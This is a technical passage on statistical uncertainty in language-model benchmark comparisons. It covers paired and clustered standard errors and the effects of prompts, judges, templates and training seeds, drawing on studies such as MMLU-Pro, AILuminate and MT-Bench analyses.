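Let dᵢ be model A's score on item i minus model B's, and let d̄ be the average difference. If the items are independent, the standard error of d̄ is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. It is related to the two models' own standard errors by

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the models' item scores. Someone who compares two published scores using only their error bars leaves out the last term. Anthropic reports that r is between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − r), which is 0.84 for the lower figure and 0.55 for the higher one.

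*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a similar gain in 40 comparisons of smaller open models. At the median, an unpaired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, which implies an r of about 0.53.

### Clustered differences

When items come in clusters, Miller applies the cluster-robust formula to the differences:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σⱼ [Σᵢ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)]² )

As with a single model's score, averaging within clusters of equal size gives nearly the same result. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out of every difference dᵢⱼ. But if model A was trained on more text about the passage's topic, it scores higher on all the questions about that passage, and clustering has to account for that gain.

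Miller illustrates the effect with two fictional models on MGSM, where "Dreadnought" scores 78.0% and "Galleon" 75.3%. With a correlation of 0.37, treating the 2,500 items as independent gives a paired standard error of about 0.95 points, so the 2.7-point lead looks significant. Clustering by problem raises the standard error to 1.7 points, and the interval for the lead then runs from −0.7 to 6.1. (When the standard errors are clustered, the r in the first formula should be the correlation between the models' cluster totals, which may differ from the item correlation. Working directly with the differences avoids the issue.)

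*Resolution Diagnostics* calculated how many questions MMLU-Pro would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size observed between two models. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, it would need 432 questions if questions are independent but 13,621 with clustering by subject, which is more than the 12,032 it has. Among nine pairs of neighbouring models, MMLU-Pro has too few questions for four pairs if questions are independent and for six with clustering.

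A gap can fail the test and still be significant. For the fourth and fifth models, clustering raises the standard error from about 0.45 to 2.5 points, but the gap is still 2.6 clustered standard errors. If the claim is about MMLU-Pro's own 14 subjects, the subjects are strata and the count of four applies.

### Prompts that favour one model

Now suppose both models answer I items under the same P prompts. The difference on item i under prompt p is

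dᵢₚ = δ + αᵢ + βₚ + γᵢₚ

Here δ is the true difference between the models, αᵢ is the extent to which item i favours model A, and βₚ is the extent to which prompt p does. The last term, γᵢₚ, contains everything specific to the cell, including the noise in both answers. The variation in βₚ is the model-by-prompt interaction. If items and prompts are random,

Var(d̄) = σ²α/I + σ²β/P + σ²γ/(IP)

This has the same form as the variance of a single model's score, so it has the same kind of floor. With σ²β = 0.0005 and five prompts, the standard error can't fall below √(0.0005/5) = 0.01, or 1.0 point, however many items the benchmark has.

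The size of σ²β depends on how similarly the two models respond to prompts. If both models have the prompt-effect variance of 0.002 from the earlier example, and their prompt effects have a correlation of rₚ, then σ²β = 2 × 0.002 × (1 − rₚ). A value of 0.0005 therefore requires a correlation of 0.875. The table uses 1,000 items and five prompts, with σ²α = 0.05 and σ²γ = 0.19, and gives errors in points.

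| Correlation of prompt effects | σ²β | Floor | True standard error | Standard error from item means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.875 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 2.21 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.004 | 2.83 | 2.98 | 0.94 |

The last column never changes because item means don't capture the shared prompt term, just as with a single model. When the correlation is below 0.5, prompts cause more error in the difference than in either model's score. The floor of 2.83 points also applies if each model gets its own five random prompts, as may happen when two companies each test their own model.

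### Do models respond to prompts alike?

The evidence suggests that different prompts often suit different models. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) ranked MMLU prompt templates by accuracy for 15 models. The models' agreement on the ranking, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, was at most about 0.25 for any subject, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.2 between two models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) judged 58 prompts by how closely each model's scores matched a gold standard, and found that prompt quality correlated weakly for almost all pairs of models. Noise in measuring prompt quality lowers these correlations, so the true ones are probably higher, but a value like 0.875 looks optimistic.

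In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos or stray characters. A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Padding the prompt with extra characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 21.6% on average, but GPT-5's by only 0.8%. Paraphrasing the questions lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7% and did not lower the Llama model's. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance probably explains some of the changes in rank. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that averaging results over many paraphrases of a benchmark's instructions, instead of using the original wording, changed the top three models for the vast majority of tasks.

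Even the small interactions found in other studies can matter. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the model-by-prompt interaction made up 0.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 9.5% for the interaction between models and the responses they rated. If 0.5% applied to each model in the example above, σ²β would be about 0.002 and the floor about 2 points. The 0.5% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from four prompts and three models.

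The interaction can be larger than the prompt effect itself. In Messing's safety data, where judge models scored the answers, prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, but the interaction between prompts and judges contributed 12.4%. Pairing two judges on the same prompts would cancel the prompt effect but not the interaction. Messing found that prompts mattered little on MMLU, though.

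### When averaging the differences is enough

Averaging the differences between the models by item gives correct error bars whenever averaging a single model's scores would, which requires independent items and prompts that are either fixed or different for every item. It also works when items share random prompts, if those prompts affect both models equally.

If the items come from templates and the claim covers new templates, the evaluator should average the differences by template instead. The template averages then vary partly because some templates favour one model, and the error bar should include that variation. If the templates differ in size, averaging by template also changes the quantity being estimated, as before.

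Neither kind of averaging is enough when the items share a few random prompts that favour one model. The evaluator then has to treat the differences dᵢₚ like the scores of a single model and use a method for crossed groupings, such as two-way clustering, because pairing reduces the variance components but leaves the groupings crossed.

### Six models on MMLU-Pro

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. A mixed model with a random effect for each subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models, only slightly below the unpaired figure of about 1.61. Adding a random effect for each question lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from paired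 differences.

The subject effect made little difference because every model answered questions from every subject, so subject difficulty mostly cancels. The difficulty of individual questions cancels too, but the first analysis counted it as noise. Adding the question effect reduced the residual variance from 0.183 to 0.127, which lowers the standard error, √(2 × residual variance/1,497).

Neither version accounts for one model doing relatively better on some subjects. Mandujano Reyes describes Miller's paired clustered formula as a special case of the fuller version. But the shared subject effect cancels from every difference, so the fuller version treats differences within a subject as uncorrelated, and the two methods agree only when they are. An analyst with random passages or templates would need to add a cluster-by-model effect, written `(1|cluster:model)` in lme4.

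In the paired tests, five of the 15 differences were significant at the 5% level. Three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the fuller mixed model, only two of these were still significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests reported at least one false difference 19% of the time. Clustering doesn't correct for running many tests, so a leaderboard with related items needs both clustering and a multiple-testing correction.

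Mandujano Reyes also simulated three benchmarks with increasingly strong clustering. For a single model's score, the clustered standard error averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. The ratio for a difference between two models depends only on cluster effects that favour one model over the other, and would be 1 without them.

### Question noise and answer noise

A paired difference also contains the randomness of both models' answers, which pairing doesn't cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this answer noise from question noise, the error from having sampled one set of questions instead of another. With K answers per question from each model, the estimate takes three steps:

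1. For each question, add the variance of A's answers to the variance of B's. The average over questions is the answer variance.
2. Average each model's answers to each question, subtract B's average from A's, and take the variance of these differences across questions.
3. Subtract the answer variance divided by K. The remainder is the question variance.

Step 3 matters because averages of a few answers are still noisy. With five answers per question on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), skipping this correction made the estimated variance wrong by about 70%, even with resampled sets of 2,000 questions.

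On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference, in points | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Combining the two methods helps so much because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging repeated answers removes the answer noise. On MATH500, the question noise in a paired difference was typically less than half the answer noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the answer noise for two training runs that started from the same model. Repeated answers therefore help much more in a comparison than in a single model's score, where differences in question difficulty remain.

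Wang made these measurements for all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' scores, the middle of Anthropic's range. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, the formula gives about 1.14 points, somewhat below the actual 1.28.

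The rule doesn't account for clusters. Wang did not apply Miller's clustered correction, and the companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), warns that SWE-bench may need one. The site lists a paired standard error of 1.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, to which question noise contributes only 0.22. Answer noise is independent from task to task, so clustering by repository can increase only the question noise. This increase matters more when an evaluator averages more answers per task. If clustering doubled question noise to 0.44 points, the total standard error would rise from 1.90 to 1.94 points with one answer per task, and from 0.29 to 0.48 with 100.

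Comparing more models doesn't solve the problem either. The site's 150 models form 11,175 pairs, but every model worked on the same 500 tasks from 12 repositories. The extra pairs show how the error varies between comparisons, but they add no repositories or prompts.

Training seeds cause a similar problem. Wang points out that the formula for answer noise requires each random choice to affect questions separately, which is true of decoding seeds but not of training seeds. A prompt shared by all the questions also breaks this condition. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed. Paired tests found significant differences more often than expected by chance on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, and less often on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. One model can therefore be reliably better than another trained by the same method.

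## How large are prompt, template and seed effects in real evaluations?

Error bars computed from item means leave out every source of error that the items share. Published measurements of these shared effects range from negligible to very large. In one safety test, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. In another experiment, adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered a model's score by 10 points under one wording and 51 under another. In some evaluations, the largest shared effect comes from the language models that grade the answers.

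### Judges as a crossed grouping

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. If three judges score every answer, judges are crossed with items, just as prompts are. A lenient judge raises all the item means equally, so an error bar computed from the spread of those means doesn't include the effect of leniency or of a shared prompt.

Besides differing in severity, judges may disagree about particular answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* measures differences in severity with its judge component, and differences in how judges order the answers with its interactions. Severity affects absolute scores, such as the share of answers rated safe. When the same panel rates everything being ranked, only the second of these differences can affect the ranking.

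Messing measured sources of variance in safety ratings on AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four language models each answered 36 prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. Three judge models rated each answer as safe or unsafe. Differences in severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, differences between items in the same hazard category for 20.8%, the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%, and the interaction between judges and the wording of their instructions for 12.4%. Most of the judges' disagreement was over the roughly 6% of answers that were borderline.

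A standard error computed from item means would include the item and item-by-judge terms but miss the severity and wording-by-judge terms, which make up 56% of the variance. It would be about right for a claim about these three judges and these wordings, but at least a third too small for a claim about judges in general.

Three judges are too few to measure judge variance precisely. But the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance whichever judge Messing left out, so a single odd judge doesn't explain the result. The share of variance attributed to items may be too low, because the analysis treats the four models' answers to one prompt as separate items.

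In this test and another on political annotation, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large.

More data doesn't remove the judge error, which is why coverage fell as Messing added matches from Chatbot Arena. Messing also calculated how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score, as reportedly happened with Llama 4. The gains are in Elo points, the site's rating scale:

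| Scoring method | 4,676 matches in all | 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With many votes, most of the luck disappears from human voting but not from a single judge with a single prompt.

### How many items can replace a second judge?

Anand's limit on the reliability of a single judge's rankings, which extra items can't raise, comes from the system-by-judge interaction, meaning one judge's particular liking for one system's answers. The main study had nine judges score 42 systems three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The limit is

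σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance of the interaction.

For MT-Bench and current judges, the limit of 0.80 means that the standard deviation of a judge's individual preferences is half that of the real differences between systems. The other three question sets had limits of 0.83 to 0.93 with the same judges, so a single judge may be good enough for them.

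Near the reliability limit, adding items helps very little. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, and one judge needed 77 items to match them. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. Resampling only the items, the usual practice, gave intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

Many published improvements are smaller than this error. Among 60 claims that Anand converted to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points. With one judge and 30 items, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. All 17 claims about MT-Bench fell below the threshold for that benchmark. These thresholds are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the full panel, including the weak judge, and from a generic scoring guide.

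Asking judges which of two answers is better almost eliminates the interaction, but it introduces another shared error, the effect of answer order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons of this kind. An evaluator therefore has to run both orders.

Adding judges helps less if they are alike. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared 16 language models' ratings of school mathematics lesson transcripts with those of trained experts, and the models agreed more with each other than with the experts. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error in predicting how much the pupils learned. Much of the remaining error was common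 to all the models, so neither averaging them nor using the formulas for crossed groupings can remove it.

Judges matter less when an evaluator measures a change in one model, because the same judge rates both versions and its constant bias cancels. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two open models before and after training on harmful advice. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. Two of the three question sets had 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan resampled whole questions, which is the right unit because each paraphrase belongs to only one question.

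### Two-way clustering in a study of political answers

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (*Framing the Narrative*, 2026) tested whether language models adapt their political answers to the user. They wrote 2,700 short user biographies, one for every combination of three ideologies, ten races, three genders, six ages and five levels of education. They put each biography before each of 116 survey questions, giving up to 313,200 answers per model. They then regressed the answers on the five attributes, separately for each of eight models.

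Answers that share a question or a biography are correlated, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recomputed the standard errors with two-way clustering by question and biography. This made the median standard error 2.8 times as large and the standard errors for ideology 8 to 19 times as large.

| Attribute | Coefficients, all models | Lost significance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 16 | 0 |
| Gender | 16 | 0 |
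| Race | 72 | 18 |
| Age | 40 | 6 |
| Education | 32 | 4 |

The main finding held after the correction. Every ideology coefficient stayed significant at the 0.1% level, because telling a model that the user is liberal or conservative has a large effect. Many of the race and age effects were only a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale, and several of these no longer differed clearly from zero. One age coefficient became significant.

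The large increase in the standard error for ideology more likely arises because ideology affects some questions much more than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attribute it to the repeated biographies, since everyone with the same biography has the same ideology, but that is equally true of race and age. Clustering by biography also couldn't multiply a standard error by more than √116, or 10.8, because each biography appears with at most 116 questions. If the effect of ideology does vary this much between questions, an analyst could get nearly the same error bar by reducing each question to one number, the average answer to liberal users minus the average answer to conservative users.

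The study also tested loaded wording, in separate experiments on political terms and on assumptions built into the questions. Of 40 effects, 38 stayed significant after clustering by topic. The published p-values appear to use the normal distribution despite there being only ten topics, but the same 38 effects remain significant with the larger t multiplier of 2.26.

### Templates

Early work on GSM-Symbolic reported that 25 language models did consistently worse on new versions of familiar school mathematics problems, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open language models and analysed the results with a mixed-effects model that gave each question its own random effect. Under the original prompt format, performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20.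 The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, so some of the decline may reflect harder arithmetic.

The correlation between items from the same template determines the error bar, and it is separate from any fall in the average score. A model's average could stay the same even if the model did well on some templates and failed others. The ρ of about 0.74 found earlier for GSM-Symbolic measures this correlation, and averaging the items within each template before computing the error bar corrects for it.

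Newer models still struggle with varied versions of hard mathematics problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the numbers in competition problems with several alternatives and recommends a strict score that rewards consistency across versions. DeepSeek-R1 and another leading model of the time lost less than 5% on the fairly easy AMC23 problems, but scores on the harder AIME problems fell by as much as 28.1% of their original value. Part of any such fall is automatic if a model has to solve every version, because a model with an independent 90% chance on each of five versions would solve all five only 59% of the time.

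The size of the effect also depends on which variants the builders keep. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites problems in ways that change their meaning and then filters the rewritten problems. Without a filter, Grok 3's score fell by 1.1%, which was not significant. With the strictest filter, it fell by 14.0%, and the number of models with a significant fall rose from 11 of 14 to all 14.

### Training seeds

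For claims about a training method, differences between training runs can exceed the error from the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. The sampling error from the benchmark's 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. If both figures describe interval widths, the combined margin is about ±7.6 points. Computing the error bar from item means would give only the ±3.4, because the seed shifts the scores of the whole run.

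Unstable training can produce much larger differences. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports three runs of Llama 2 fine-tuned on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One run showed no drop in performance, one dropped by 11%, and one collapsed entirely. A standard error computed from a single run cannot capture this variation between runs.

Pretraining seeds seem to matter less for broad averages. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation across training seeds was about 0.4 to 0.6 points in two sets of models with 1.3 billion parameters, and below 0.1 in two sets with 3.3 billion. But each figure comes from only three seeds, so an estimate of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3.5.

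Narrower measures vary more across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model improves if it is first trained on artificial data. The effect had the same direction across three seeds in every category of downstream task, but on BLiMP, a grammar test, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The models trained without this step differed by 1.6 points on BLiMP. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more across fine-tuning seeds than MMLU scores did, with bias scores near zero for some seeds and much higher for others.

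Few developers can afford to train a large model more than once, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few saved versions from one training run in place of the variation between runs. This can work if the two are similar in size. But any lasting effect of the seed is present in all the saved versions, so it doesn't add to their spread, just as a prompt effect shared by all items doesn't add to the spread of item means.

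### Why are some prompt effects so much larger than others?

| Evaluation | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, three models | Four equivalent wordings | Accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% |
| AILuminate | Wording of the judges' instructions | Under 0.5% of the variance |
| MT-Bench, 14 models | Three prompt configurations per model | 56% of the variance between systems |
| Political questions, ten models | Loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" | Model changes sides in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones |
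| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B | Wording around two solved examples | Examples cost 10 to 51 points |

The range of prompts that the evaluator allows explains much of the difference. In Messing's MMLU data, items and their interactions with models accounted for 90.4% of the variance, and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%. Messing also cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. An evaluator who rejects faulty prompts will find a smaller effect than one who samples whatever people might type.

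A share of variance applies only to the design it was measured in, so the number of items matters too. Messing used 200 MMLU questions, for which the naive standard error at this accuracy is about 2.6 points. The four wordings imply a standard deviation between prompts of about 0.7 points, which adds little to the total standard error. With all 14,042 questions, the naive standard error falls to 0.3 points, and the true standard error with one random prompt would be about 2.4 times as large.

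A factual question has the same answer whether the instruction is polite or curt, but the answer to a political question may depend on wording because a loaded term can change what the question implies. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore interpret their result as sensitivity to loaded wording. Averaging over such wordings would hide the effect they wanted to measure, so the wording should be fixed.

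Newer and larger models are often, but not always, less sensitive to prompt changes. On the multiple-choice political questions, loaded terms made GPT-6 Luna change sides in 20.9% of pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for each of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5. *Brittlebench* found GPT-5 robust to some changes but not to paraphrasing.

The ARC-Easy result comes from *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), which tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. It crossed four wordings with four orders of the answer options, both with and without two solved examples. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with them. Most of the loss disappeared when the same examples were presented as earlier turns in a chat, so this is an effect of format. A few-shot seed that selected different examples could add further variation.

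Li and Ni also tested item means directly by splitting the 16 prompt configurations into two halves and comparing each model with itself across the halves. For each of the 2,365 questions, they averaged the scores over the prompts, then computed the error bar from the variation between questions. They set the error rate at 5%, but when they pooled the results with and without examples in the prompt, 18.7% of the comparisons found a winner even though there was no real difference. On one benchmark the rate was 30.5%. Requiring the same winner both with and without examples cut the overall rate to 3.6%, but also made the test miss more real differences.

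Rankings were fairly stable when all the models shared the same prompts. Li and Ni found a consistent winner in 93 pairs of models on ARC-Easy. On four new wordings, only one of those results reversed.

Scaffolds cause a similar problem in agent tests. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models, under six scaffolds, at the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model-by-scaffold interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared using one randomly chosen scaffold, the difference between them has a standard error of at least 5 points, so a gap needs to be nearly 10 points to be significant. The leaderboard's intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's intervals separated none.

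### Where item means would have been adequate

| Study and test | Main components or effect | Would item means have been adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Judges 43.8%, items 20.8%, item-by-judge 16.7%, prompt-by-judge 12.4% | Only for a fixed panel and fixed wordings |
| Messing, MMLU | Items and item-by-model 90.4%, prompt terms 2.7% | Nearly, with 200 questions; not with all 14,042 and one random prompt |
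| Messing, Terminal-Bench | Model-by-scaffold standard deviation of 3.5 points | Only for a fixed scaffold |
| Anand, MT-Bench scores | System-by-judge standard deviation half that between systems | Only for fixed judges |
| Anand, pairwise choices | System-by-judge term close to zero | Nearly, if both orders are used |
| Kaplan, changes in one model | Mostly the model's own variability | Yes, averaging the paraphrases of each question |
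| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, biographies | Ideology errors 8 to 19 times the naive ones | Probably, using one liberal–conservative difference per question |
| Li and Ni, four benchmarks | False winners in 18.7% of self-comparisons | Only for fixed prompts |
| Długosz and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic | Significant changes in 8 of 20 models | Yes, if versions of one question are averaged together |
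| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Seed variation about twice the sampling error | Only for one trained model |
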